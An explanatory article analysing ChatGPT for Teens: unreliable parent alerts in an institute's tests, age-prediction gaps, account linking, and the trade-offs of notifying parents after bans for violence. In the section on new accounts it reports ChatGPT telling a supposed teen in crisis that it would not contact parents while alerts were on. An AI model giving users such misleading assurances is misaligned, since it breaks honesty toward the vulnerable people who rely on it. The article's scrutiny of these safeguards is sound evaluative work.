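OpenAI's alerts about self-harm and eating disorders appear unreliable. Testers posing as teenagers in crisis used more than a dozen new linked accounts without triggering an alert. Two accounts that had been in use longer produced four alerts in total. The tests did not cover the ban notice, so they do not show whether parents hear about bans for violence.

### The test and the people behind it

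The figures come from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the full text of the assessment that rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens (13 July to 17 August) and half after it (25 August to 28 September). The first round used paid accounts, some set up as 13-year-olds with a linked parent and others as 17-year-olds without one. The second round repeated the prompts on similar accounts and added free ones, with stated ages from 13 to 17. The institute also tested several accounts with a stated age of 19. Testers mostly left the settings at their defaults.

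The mental health part of the test used 390 different prompts. Before anyone ran them, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline number, so nobody could adjust the standard to fit ChatGPT's responses. Testers recorded whether each response named a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource, and whether it encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult.

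The institute acknowledges several limits. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so differences between the two rounds may not be due to ChatGPT for Teens. The testers used only accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area and did not try voice mode, image generation or group chats. The institute also didn't calculate how often its raters agreed. That matters much less for alerts, which either arrive or don't, than for judgments about the quality of a response.

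The Youth AI Safety Institute's funding is another reason to treat its findings with care. The institute takes money from philanthropy and from industry, including companies whose products it evaluates. Its parent organization, Common Sense Media, receives money from OpenAI, according to *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. Teach Magazine reported that the institute keeps funders' current employees off its board of advisers. The institute let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors but gave the company no say over the findings. OpenAI's money doesn't seem to have made the institute lenient, since its verdict on ChatGPT was harsh. But an advocacy group can also gain from a harsh verdict, so it's worth looking at the numbers as well as the label.

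### What "Unacceptable Risk" means

According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, raters score each harm they document by how bad it would be and how likely it is. A severe harm gets the worst rating even if it is only "infrequent", and good results elsewhere can't make up for it. ChatGPT received "Unacceptable" on two of the institute's eight principles, "High" on four and "Moderate" on two.

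ChatGPT's record at recognizing crises lowered its safety score. The institute wants a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. ChatGPT fell below that level on three of the five severe harms in the test: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and beliefs that reflect psychosis or mania. It did much better at refusing dangerous requests, and the institute found that it generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food.

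Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT "High Risk" in October 2025, and "Unacceptable" for mental health support a month later. The institute has since added harder tests, so it warns that the new rating doesn't prove the product got worse. It also found weaknesses in age prediction, break reminders, quiet hours and homework help. Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, told NPR that "we're recommending that teens don't use it" (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026).

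### New accounts: no alerts

To find out what it takes to trigger an alert, the institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account before the first conversation. It divided the accounts evenly among four invented teenagers:

- a 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts;
- a 13-year-old who was hurting herself;
- a 17-year-old who was restricting her food after earlier residential treatment;
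- a 16-year-old who was purging.

Each had a backstory and a script for how the disclosures would deepen.

The testers then varied the length of the conversations. Some lasted less than five minutes and others 15, 30 or 45 minutes, and two of the characters also talked for an hour. Every character disclosed the problem explicitly within the first few exchanges and kept doing so.

No alert arrived, either within OpenAI's one-hour target or later. In one exchange on a linked account, ChatGPT told the supposed teenager that it would not contact parents, although the alerts were switched on. That may be true in a narrow sense, since OpenAI's reviewers, not the chatbot, decide whether to send an alert. But a teenager who believed it and later learned that a parent had been alerted would have good reason to feel deceived.

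Half of the characters had eating disorders, and OpenAI did not switch on its alerts about eating disorders until 10 September, more than three weeks after announcing them. Conversations before that date could not have triggered one. The assessment gives no dates for this part of the test, but at least some of the conversations probably took place after the alerts were switched on. A screenshot dated 17 September comes from a free, linked account with a stated age of 16, the age of the character who purged.

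### Longer-running accounts: four alerts

The other evidence comes from the main mental health test, which the testers ran on linked accounts for weeks. During the test, the institute also counted the alerts that reached the parent's account.

| | New accounts | Older account, before the launch | Older account, after the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | More than a dozen, free | One, paid, stated age 13 | One, paid, stated age 13 |
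| Amount of testing | Conversations of under 5 to 60 minutes | 990 prompts | 450 prompts |
| Prompts that psychiatrists thought called for a crisis resource | Not counted; every conversation included explicit disclosures | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | None arrived | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

Three of the four alerts concerned suicide and self-harm, and the fourth concerned disordered eating. OpenAI alerted parents much more quickly after the launch. Before it, a parent could have waited three days to learn of a disclosure that called for immediate help.

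The ratio in the headline of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes the system look worse than it was. Of the 450 prompts, 199 did not call for a crisis resource, and others concerned conditions such as psychosis, for which OpenAI has announced no alert. The psychiatrists were also judging whether ChatGPT should offer help, not whether OpenAI should contact a parent. Parents would not want a separate text message for each of the 251 prompts that did call for a crisis resource. If we count by type of concern instead, the parent in the second round received alerts about both self-harm and disordered eating, each within an hour, which is roughly what OpenAI promises.

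The alerts still had two practical faults. Neither of the later alerts told the parent when the conversation took place, so a parent could not tell a crisis that evening from one several days old. OpenAI also did not repeat the alerts when the testers kept raising the same subjects. A parent who got one alert in late August, had a reassuring talk with the teenager and heard nothing more might reasonably have concluded that the problem had passed.

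When the institute tested AI mental health apps made for teenagers, the same kind of disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. The institute accepts that a product as large as ChatGPT may need a different mechanism, but parents may well expect something similar. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents who trust OpenAI's announcements will hear that "this chatbot will tell you if your kid is in trouble".

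### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI rejects the result for the new accounts. Its main objection, according to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), is that much of the testing took place before the parents' and teenagers' accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The company was a little less certain in its statement to the Associated Press, saying that the bulk of the tests "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete".

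An OpenAI representative told Tech Times UK that the company uses this time to check the parent's identity, to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. The delay happens only once, when the accounts are linked, and is often much shorter. After that, OpenAI says, it has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour.

This objection is serious because the delay could explain why there were no alerts at all, even if detection worked. The institute learned of the delay, which OpenAI put at about three hours, only when the company reviewed the draft. It then checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. None had produced an alert, so the institute stood by its conclusion.

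The institute did not publish how many accounts fell into each group, which affects how strong the evidence is. If OpenAI's system caught half of all conversations like these, each independently of the others, the chance of it missing all 15 would be about 1 in 33,000. If only five of the accounts had been linked long enough, the chance of it missing all five would be about 3%. A system that caught one conversation in ten would miss all five more often than not. The test is therefore good evidence against a highly reliable system, but it doesn't show how unreliable this one is. OpenAI could probably settle the question from its own records if the institute told it which accounts to look up.

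Even if OpenAI is right about every account, the delay is a problem for families. The institute says its accounts were successfully linked before the conversations began, so its testers evidently had no sign that the alerts weren't running yet. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after reviewing the draft. A worried parent might well link the accounts the same evening something seems wrong, when a delay matters most.

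The objection also doesn't explain the alert that took three days in the first round, because checks that last a few hours would have finished long before then.

### Do alerts depend on an account's history?

Beyond finding the alerts unreliable, the institute infers that OpenAI's system responds to a history built up over time and not to the severity of any one disclosure, because alerts came only from accounts with weeks of conversation about sensitive subjects. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT for homework for months and then mentioned suicide for the first time would be no more likely to trigger an alert than the new accounts in the test.

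There is some support for this. OpenAI has said that it looks for patterns across long conversations, at least for violence. A system designed to avoid alerting parents over one dark joke would plausibly wait for more evidence. The contrast between the old and new accounts is also clear.

But the institute's own dates don't fit the idea well. The first alert before the launch arrived three hours after the first crisis disclosure, so the account had three hours of such history, not weeks, unless other testing came earlier. After the launch, the test that led to the self-harm alert took place on 28 August, three days into the second round. That account can't have had weeks of history either, unless the testers had been using it before the round began. The eating disorder alert followed a test on 11 September, one day after OpenAI switched on that kind of alert, so it could hardly have come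 sooner, whatever the account's history.

The two sets of accounts also differed in ways other than their history. All four alerts came from paid accounts, while all the new accounts were free. OpenAI has not said that it treats the two differently, and it has no obvious reason to, but the test can't rule it out. The new accounts were also used for long role-plays in which a character pressed ChatGPT for support or disguised a request, while the older ones were used for a set of prepared prompts. Software might recognize one kind of conversation more easily than the other.

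An alert can fail to go out because the software flags nothing or because a human reviewer decides against sending it. A reviewer might doubt a brand-new account whose first message describes a crisis in detail. The institute could see that no alert arrived, but not whether the software or a reviewer was the reason.

Chance may also have played a part. If the system catches only a small share of crises, an account with hundreds of them will eventually set off an alert, while an account with only one usually won't. That would produce the same contrast between old and new accounts even if OpenAI ignored an account's history.

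A small experiment would be enough to distinguish between these explanations and help parents decide whether to rely on the alerts. Testers could link several free and paid accounts a week in advance, use some of each type for ordinary homework and the others for sensitive subjects, and then make the same disclosure on all of them.

Whichever explanation is right, an alert deserves parents' attention, but the absence of one is poor evidence that a teenager is safe.

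### What ChatGPT offers a teenager in crisis

When no alert goes out, it matters a lot whether ChatGPT itself points the teenager towards help. Across the 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, the institute found that ChatGPT offered some kind of resource 77% of the time before the launch and 74% after. The drop is about six prompts and could easily be chance.

Other changes were larger. ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in 33% of its responses before the launch but in only 23% afterwards. In responses about suicide and self-harm, where a hotline matters most, the share dropped from 88% to 77%. The share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The clinicians thought much of the advice was sound.

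OpenAI responded that its larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 over the same period, Fried reported. Both findings could be true, because the total could rise if more teenagers raised these subjects or if ChatGPT displayed hotlines in conversations unlike the institute's. Comparing the two findings would require OpenAI to publish how often ChatGPT shows a hotline when one is warranted, a figure Fried's report does not include.

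### The ban notice is a separate question

None of this tests the ban notice OpenAI introduced in July. The fictional teenagers were a danger to themselves, not to other people, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's five severe harms do not include violence against others. The assessment also did not count ban notices, and OpenAI's total for police referrals is not a count of them.

The results for self-harm alerts apply only partly to ban notices. A ban is a definite event in OpenAI's records, so notifying a parent of one should be simpler than deciding whether a sad conversation warrants an alert. Detecting the threat that leads to a ban may be just as hard as detecting a risk of self-harm. The delay after linking could also matter if OpenAI banned a teenager within hours of a parent linking accounts.

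Outsiders would struggle to test the notice on their own. A researcher who typed a convincing threat against a school could lose the account and might also prompt a call to the police. A safe test would need OpenAI's agreement and accounts that its investigators could identify afterwards. The scripts should include fiction, gaming and angry outbursts as well as threats, because a test using only threats would not show whether the system also bans teenagers for writing horror stories.

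OpenAI could answer the simpler questions without an experiment by publishing how many linked teenagers' accounts it closed over violence, how many notices it sent and how long they took to arrive. If it closed 100 such accounts and sent 80 notices, it would need to explain why 20 closures led to no notice. Some of those parents might have opted out. The number of bans it reversed on appeal would give a rough idea of false alarms, though only among teenagers who appealed. To estimate how many threats OpenAI missed, independent reviewers would have to read a sample of conversations that led to no ban, with strict protection for the teenagers' privacy.

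The institute complained in October that OpenAI had published no safety data for individual features, and asked it to disclose what triggers an alert and how long an alert should take to arrive. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report would be an obvious place to publish such data.

Even a complete set of counts would not show whether the notices prevent violence, because attacks by teenagers are so rare that a fall from one year to the next could be chance. It would be more practical to ask parents, some weeks after a notice, whether they understood it, whether they talked to their child, and whether they locked away a weapon or found professional help.

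## Which teenagers do these measures reach?

Content protections and break reminders can reach any teenager whose account OpenAI treats as a teen's. Ban notices also require a linked parent, and OpenAI does not appear to have published how many teenagers have one. A teenager who signs up with an adult's birth date may get none of these measures. In one test, accounts registered to 19-year-olds stayed adult accounts even after their users said they were 13.

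### What must be in place before a ban

OpenAI can tell a parent about a ban only if:

- the teenager was using their own account, not a parent's or a friend's;
- OpenAI treated that account as belonging to someone under 18;
- a parent or guardian had linked an account to it;
- nobody had since ended the link;
- the parent had left safety notifications on and could still be reached by email, text or push notification.

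The last condition is the easiest to meet, because notifications are on by default. Linking accounts takes more effort, because the parent needs a ChatGPT account too and the teenager has to agree.

The alerts about self-harm and eating disorders depend on the same conditions. Parents also need a link to set quiet hours. Teenagers without one can set quiet hours for themselves, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute, but that helps only those who already want to cut down.

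The default content protections and the break reminders work without a linked parent account, so they depend only on whether OpenAI knows, or correctly guesses, that the user is a teenager.

### How OpenAI decides who is a teenager

OpenAI asks new ChatGPT users for their age but does not routinely check the answer. The institute's testers registered accounts with ages from 13 to 19, and OpenAI never asked them for proof. It also uses age prediction, which is mainly useful for identifying teenagers who claim to be adults.

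On 20 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rolling out age prediction on its consumer plans and that the EU would follow within weeks. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the system combines the user's stated age with how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active and how their use changes over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says it also considers the general topics they discuss. The estimate can override the birth date a user gave, and it can change, so an account may move into ChatGPT for Teens after months as an adult account.

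OpenAI says that when it is not confident about someone's age, it defaults to "a safer experience". This will inevitably put some adults in the teen version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that this was happening and that some of these adults saw the correction process as an invasion of privacy.

An adult whose account moves into the teen version gets an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops running age prediction on the account.

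Adults therefore have a way and a reason to correct a mistake. A teenager whom OpenAI wrongly treats as an adult has little reason to report the error, and a parent may never find out. Parents can check by opening Settings, then Account, in the teenager's own ChatGPT. The "Age" entry there shows whether OpenAI treats the user as under 18.

### How often does age prediction miss teenagers?

Neither the January announcement nor the help page gives an error rate. The only public figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report in March 2026 about OpenAI's plans for an erotic "adult mode", which the company has since postponed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the system at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so that rate would put about 12 million teenagers in the adult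 version.

OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The system may have improved since then.

Neither article makes clear which minors the 12% error rate covers. This matters because the system uses a person's stated age as one of its signals, so it should classify a 15-year-old who gave her real age much more easily than one who claimed to be 20. If the figure covers both groups, the error rate among those who lied could be far higher than 12%.

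OpenAI could identify more teenagers by having its system classify users as under 18 more readily, but it would then misclassify more adults. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. If about 1.1 billion of them are adults, wrongly flagging 1% would put 11 million adults in the teen version. That gives OpenAI a commercial reason to tolerate some missed teenagers, whatever its stated default.

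### The test with 19-year-olds' accounts

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested age prediction as part of the assessment it published in October. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then used them while posing as young adolescents. Over seven days, they entered about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours.

They gave many hints about their age. They asked about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework. They talked about wanting a driver's license and needing permission and rides from their parents. Some said outright that they were 13 and in middle school.

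None of the accounts moved into ChatGPT for Teens. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged that the user was a minor and correctly gave the age as 13, but the testers saw no added safeguards and no request to verify age. The institute warns that this could mislead families. A parent who sees ChatGPT refer to a child as 13 might reasonably assume that the teen protections are on.

OpenAI may need more than a week to judge a new account, because it looks at the account's age and at patterns over time. It hasn't said how long the process usually takes, and the institute has asked it to. A few accounts used by testers in one part of California also aren't enough to estimate an error rate for teenagers in general.

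Even so, a 12% error rate is unlikely to explain this result. If the system had a 12% chance of missing each account like these, independently of the others, the chance of it missing all three would be less than 0.2%. More likely, the system does much worse on new accounts with a false adult birth date, at least in the first week. It is also unclear why a user saying she is 13 doesn't raise enough doubt to trigger the "safer experience" OpenAI promises.

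In November 2025, before OpenAI announced the rollout of age prediction, the Family Online Safety Institute tested the parental controls in an older version of ChatGPT with a simulated teen account. It found weaknesses in how OpenAI established age and delays in enforcing the controls, TechRepublic reported.

Children under 13 are a harder case because OpenAI doesn't allow them to use ChatGPT, though some evidently do. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's 2026 survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, 40% mentioned using ChatGPT. A 12-year-old who wants an account has to give a false age, and whether she gets the teen protections may depend on whether she types 13 or 18.

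### How many parents have linked accounts?

OpenAI knows how many teen accounts have a linked parent, because its systems create each link. It released its first figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on 7 October. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters story, lists figures on time spent, break reminders and learning tools, but not the share of teenagers with linked accounts.

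Some indirect evidence suggests that many parents won't have linked accounts with their teenager. Parents are unlikely to set up controls for something they don't know their teenager uses. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 64% of American teenagers use AI chatbots, while only about half of parents say their teenager does (51%, according to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*).

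If the two groups represent the same 100 families, and every parent who said yes was right, then 64 of the teenagers use chatbots and 51 of their parents say so. As a rough minimum, that leaves 13 users, about a fifth, whose parents don't say so. The survey covered chatbots in general, so the share for ChatGPT could be different.

A parent who knows that their teenager uses ChatGPT still has to learn that the controls exist, set them up and persuade the teenager to accept them. OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission but doesn't verify it at sign-up, so a family can easily miss the most natural time to link accounts.

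### Ending the link, or avoiding it

When a teenager ends the link, the alerts and the parent's quiet hours stop. If the parent had switched off Health, a feature that can connect to a user's health data, OpenAI lifts that restriction too. The default protections and break reminders stay, because the account is still a teen's.

When a teenager unlinks their account, OpenAI tells the parent, who then has a reason to start a conversation. But in ChatGPT, the parent can only send a new invitation, which the teenager may decline.

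OpenAI can also end a link too early by wrongly deciding that a teenager has turned 18. It is gradually introducing automatic moves to adult accounts, and it notifies the teenager and the linked parent about a week before the move. The parent can't correct a mistake because, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, only the account holder can verify their age. A 16-year-old who wanted an adult account could do nothing, and the link would end.

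A second account is a less noticeable way round the controls. A link covers only one account, so the teenager could keep the linked account for homework and use the other for everything else. The parent would get no message about unlinking, because the original link would still be in place, and quiet hours would appear to be working. If the teenager gave an adult's age for the second account, the default protections might not apply either.

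The same route may be open to a teenager after a ban. OpenAI tries to stop banned users from returning, but Van Rootselaar managed to return. A teenager who did the same would again start without a linked parent, so the parent would get no notice of a second ban unless the family had linked the new account. A parent who received the first notice would at least know to ask about other accounts.

### A worked example

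Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 teenagers use ChatGPT, each with one account. OpenAI recognizes 80 of them as teenagers, and 16 of those 80 have linked their account with a parent's. OpenAI could tell a parent about a ban for only those 16, while a measure that applied to every recognized teenager would reach all 80.

| Measure | What it requires | Teenagers covered, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
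| Referral to the police | An account | 100 |
| Default content protections | OpenAI treats the account as a teen's | 80 |
| More frequent break reminders | OpenAI treats the account as a teen's | 80 |
| Quiet hours set by a parent | A teen account and a current link | Up to 16 |
| Self-harm alert and ban notice | A teen account, a current link and notifications switched on | Up to 16 |

The figure of 16 is a maximum. If two of those teenagers have since ended the link and one other parent has turned off notifications, 13 remain. OpenAI also has to detect the threat. If all 13 teenagers made a threat and OpenAI detected half of them, only six or seven parents would hear about one.

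Persuading more families to link accounts would extend ban notices to more teenagers' parents than perfecting age prediction would. If OpenAI recognized all 100 teenagers and a fifth still had linked parents, the number whose parents could be notified would rise from 16 to 20. Even that is probably too optimistic, because teenagers who lied about their age seem less likely to accept a link. If OpenAI still recognized only 80 but the share with linked parents doubled to two fifths, the number would rise to 32. But better age prediction would also bring the content protections and break reminders to the 20 teenagers who now miss them, whether or not their parents link.

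The share of linked accounts matters even more if it is low. If 5% of accounts were linked, four of the 100 teenagers would have a parent who could get a notice, and perfect age prediction would raise that to five.

The average could also be misleading, because the teenagers OpenAI bans for violence may not be typical. Parents who are already worried may be more likely to link accounts, in which case notices would reach more of the families that need them. But a teenager who is planning to hurt someone has an obvious reason to refuse a link or use another account. OpenAI could find out which effect is stronger by checking whether the teenagers it bans for violence are more or less likely to have linked accounts than its teenage users overall.

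## Should parents be told, and what could go wrong?

OpenAI is probably right to tell parents when it bans their teenager over violence. The teenager loses the account either way, and a parent can usually do more about the danger than OpenAI can. But most of the banned teenagers may turn out to be harmless, and a few will have dangerous parents. The notice also omits the information a family would most need in an emergency.

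### The case for telling parents

A ban alone doesn't help a teenager who really is dangerous. Afterward, ChatGPT can no longer suggest a hotline or a trusted adult, and OpenAI can no longer see whether the talk of violence is getting worse. Without a notice or a call to the police, nobody in the teenager's life may know that anything has happened.

Parents know things that OpenAI's reviewers don't, and they can act on them. They know whether their child writes horror stories, whether someone at school has been bullying the child and whether there is a gun in the house. They can lock the gun away, call a doctor or keep the child home from school. Moonshot's founder made this argument in the statement OpenAI published. The argument is sound, although she isn't neutral, because her organization advised OpenAI.

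It also fits findings from threat assessment, the practice of working out whether someone who has alarmed others is moving towards an attack. In a US Secret Service study of foiled school attacks, students, classmates or peers had observed 69% of the communications about the plans, Barr reported for ABC News. The agency called families critical to identifying troubling behavior. Its research chief said that when someone reports a plot early, the student can often get treatment instead of facing prosecution.

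These plots were all foiled, usually because someone noticed something, so they can't show how often a teenager plans an attack and tells nobody. They suggest that other teenagers often see the warning signs first, and that a parent may need to hear about them from someone else.

Parents also often overestimate how much they know about their teenagers' activities and how much their children tell them, according to *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing*, a summary of research on Swedish adolescents. In that research, the strongest predictor of what parents know is how willing teenagers are to talk. A teenager who is hiding a plan is unlikely to volunteer it, so a notice could tell parents something they would not learn from ordinary conversation.

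### How many notices would be false alarms?

Attacks by teenagers are so rare that even a very accurate system would mostly flag harmless people. The following numbers are all assumptions, because OpenAI has not published the real ones.

Take one million teenagers with linked accounts, 10 of whom are planning serious violence. The system catches 80% of the dangerous teenagers and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest, or one in 10,000. If every flag led to a ban and a notice, the result would be:

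- true notices: 10 × 0.80 = 8
- false notices: 999,990 × 0.0001 ≈ 100

Parents would receive about 108 notices, and only 7% would concern a dangerous teenager. The share is this low, even though the system makes very few mistakes per person, because there are 100,000 harmless teenagers for every dangerous one. The system would also miss two of the 10 dangerous teenagers.

Human review could change this a lot. The table shows what would happen if people checked every flag before OpenAI banned anyone.

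| Assumed quality of the review | True notices | False notices | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Reviewers dismiss 90% of false flags and no true ones | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| Reviewers dismiss 90% of false flags and 2 of the 8 true ones | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| Reviewers dismiss 99% of false flags and no true ones | 8 | 1 | 89% |

The third row is the most worrying. A reviewer who gives teenagers the benefit of the doubt will spare many families a false alarm, but may also mistake a real plan for a short story.

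The benefit of review also depends on how many teenagers the software flags. If it flagged 1% of harmless teenagers, reviewers would have about 10,000 false flags to check. They would have to dismiss 99% of them to bring the number of false notices back to 100.

Some of these "false" notices would still be worth sending. A boy who threatens to stab a classmate without meaning it isn't dangerous in the sense used here, but OpenAI is right to ban him, and most parents would want to know. Banning a girl over a horror story, however, is a real mistake.

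Whether 100 false notices are too many depends on how much harm each one does. Without review, there are 12.5 false notices for every true one. If one true notice in 20 prevented an attack, parents would receive 250 false notices for each attack prevented. I expect most people would accept 250 unpleasant family conversations to prevent one attack, as long as the false notices led to nothing worse.

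### What schools have learned from monitoring

American schools have used similar software for years. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) identified 14 companies that sell it and analyzed their websites. Ten companies reported using AI to flag students' activity, but only six reported having a team of people to review the flags. These are the companies' own claims, and the researchers found few studies of whether the software works.

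*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle, a program that scans students' school accounts, alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in 10 months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be nonissues, including over 200 set off by homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

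About a third of the Lawrence alerts were therefore worth looking into, far more than the 7% in the calculation above. This is probably because Gaggle flags problems such as bullying and self-harm, which are much more common than planned attacks. A system that flagged only potential future attackers would be unlikely to match that rate.

Broad monitoring can also flag harmless behavior. In Vancouver, Washington, the monitoring software Gaggle sent alerts about almost 2,200 students in one year, roughly one in ten of the district's students, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. One student had to see the principal after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene. A counselor at another school in the district saw some value even in false alarms, because they gave her a reason to meet students she didn't know.

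Human review evidently doesn't catch every false alarm. Gaggle says trained staff check flagged material for false positives before schools see it, according to a news report republished by the AI Incident Database. If so, they failed to stop the homework alerts in Lawrence. One reason, according to *Social Media Surveillance in Schools*, a commentary on the public health questions, is that adults can easily misread teenagers' memes and online slang.

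These error rates don't apply directly to OpenAI, because Gaggle alerts schools to many kinds of concern, while OpenAI sends a ban notice only after closing an account over violence. Schools also impose Gaggle's monitoring, whereas a teenager has to agree to link accounts with a parent. OpenAI probably still makes the same kinds of mistake, since students give ChatGPT the same essays and stories that they write in their school accounts.

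### When the parent is the danger

Some teenagers write about violence because they live with it. A 14-year-old whose father beats her might tell ChatGPT that she will stab him the next time he does. If OpenAI treated this as a threat and banned her, and her father was the linked parent, he would get the notice. He wouldn't see her words, but he could demand an explanation and might well guess that she had threatened him.

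A teenager can refuse to link her account to her father's, link it to her mother's instead, or end the link later. But a controlling father may not let her choose freely, and OpenAI would tell him if she unlinked. OpenAI's help page lists no exception for a parent who may be violent and no way for a teenager to report such a parent.

This is a good argument for letting reviewers withhold a notice. A reviewer who read the whole conversation would probably see why the girl had written it, and could look for a safer way to get her help. OpenAI hasn't said whether its reviewers can withhold notices. If they can't, the policy could seriously harm a small number of teenagers who already have the least protection at home.

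O'Daffer and colleagues warn that school monitoring can reveal that a student is LGBTQ+. OpenAI's ban notice mentions only violence and leaves out the conversation, so a parent would not learn this from the notice, but the teenager might still face questions about what else was in the chats.

### Would teenagers stop confiding?

If teenagers expect ChatGPT to report them, they may say less to it or move to a service that tells nobody. No study appears to have measured this effect for ban notices, but research on health care gives some idea of the risk.

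In *Confidentiality in health care*, a survey of 1,295 high school students, 58% had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents. A quarter said they would go without care in some situations if their parents might find out.

*Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health care services* (2002) surveyed 950 girls under 18 at Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin about what they would do if the clinic had to notify their parents about prescription contraceptives. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop using some or all of the clinic's sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for infections. Nearly all said they would keep having sex.

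A larger survey, of 1,526 girls at publicly funded clinics in 33 states, was more reassuring. Most said they would keep using the clinic or switch to over-the-counter contraceptives, MDedge reported. About 60% said their parents already knew they went there.

Both clinic surveys asked about a hypothetical rule, and people don't always do what they predict. The rule would also have applied to ordinary care that many girls needed. OpenAI's notice goes to parents only after a ban for violence, so a teenager who wants to talk about loneliness or a breakup has much less to fear, provided they understand how narrow the policy is. A teenager who is seriously planning an attack has the most reason to leave ChatGPT.

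How parents respond to the notice could matter more than the notice itself. Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,215 adolescents in eight countries at ages 13, 15 and 16 for *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control*. Those whose parents used psychological control, such as guilt or withdrawing affection, felt more overcontrolled and went on to tell their parents less. Setting rules made no measurable difference to how much they disclosed. Asking questions predicted more disclosure only when the researchers left out the survey items about secrecy.

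For *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* (2019), Kapetanovic, Boele and Skoog surveyed 1,515 Swedish adolescents once a year for three years, starting at about age 13, to study changes within the same families. Parents' questions and teenagers' openness each predicted the other a year later, and greater openness predicted less delinquency. But according to the summary of the Swedish cohort, questioning can make things worse where the relationship is already poor.

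This research supports OpenAI's advice to listen without judgment, though none of it involved a company telling parents that their child had threatened someone. A parent who responds to the notice with a calm conversation is more likely to learn what happened than one who shames the teenager.

### Too little information to act on

The notice doesn't include the conversation, so a parent can't tell a stupid joke from a plan. If most notices are false alarms, a parent who accepts "it was a joke" will usually be right, but accepting that explanation when the plan was real could be disastrous.

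The monitoring software usually sends school officials the flagged text along with the student's name, which is how officials in Lawrence could dismiss so many alerts. A parent who gets a ban notice has to make a similar judgment without seeing the flagged text.

There are good reasons not to send parents the whole transcript. It could contain private matters unrelated to violence, and OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* states that teenagers "have their own privacy rights" within parental controls. Copies can also leak. Newsday reported that journalists investigating school monitoring accidentally received almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents. The documents had no password, so anyone with the link could read them.

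OpenAI could take a middle option and tell the parent whether the teenager had named a target, a date or a weapon, without quoting the chat. These details would help a parent decide whether to call the police right away or talk to the teenager first. They would also reveal more to an abusive parent, which is another reason to let reviewers withhold a notice.

### The parent or the police?

If an attack is imminent, telling only a parent would be a serious mistake. The parent may be asleep, may not believe the notice or may decide to handle it privately. Barr reported that the Secret Service's research chief acknowledged that parents "can be in denial". OpenAI's help page doesn't mention any follow-up if a parent does nothing.

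The parent may even be the target. Van Rootselaar killed her mother before she went to the school, and the teenager charged in Massachusetts is accused of killing his mother. If a notice doesn't say whom the teenager threatened, a parent could confront the teenager without knowing the danger.

OpenAI answers that it also notifies the police when the risk is imminent and credible. In those cases it tells both the parents and the police, and in less urgent cases it tells only the parents. That is a reasonable division, but it only works if reviewers don't notify a parent instead of the police when the decision to call the police is difficult.

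Calling the police too readily also does harm. Lurye describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. She replied in a school chat, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle flagged the message, and the police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated it as "a teachable moment". Notifying her parents would have been a much better response.

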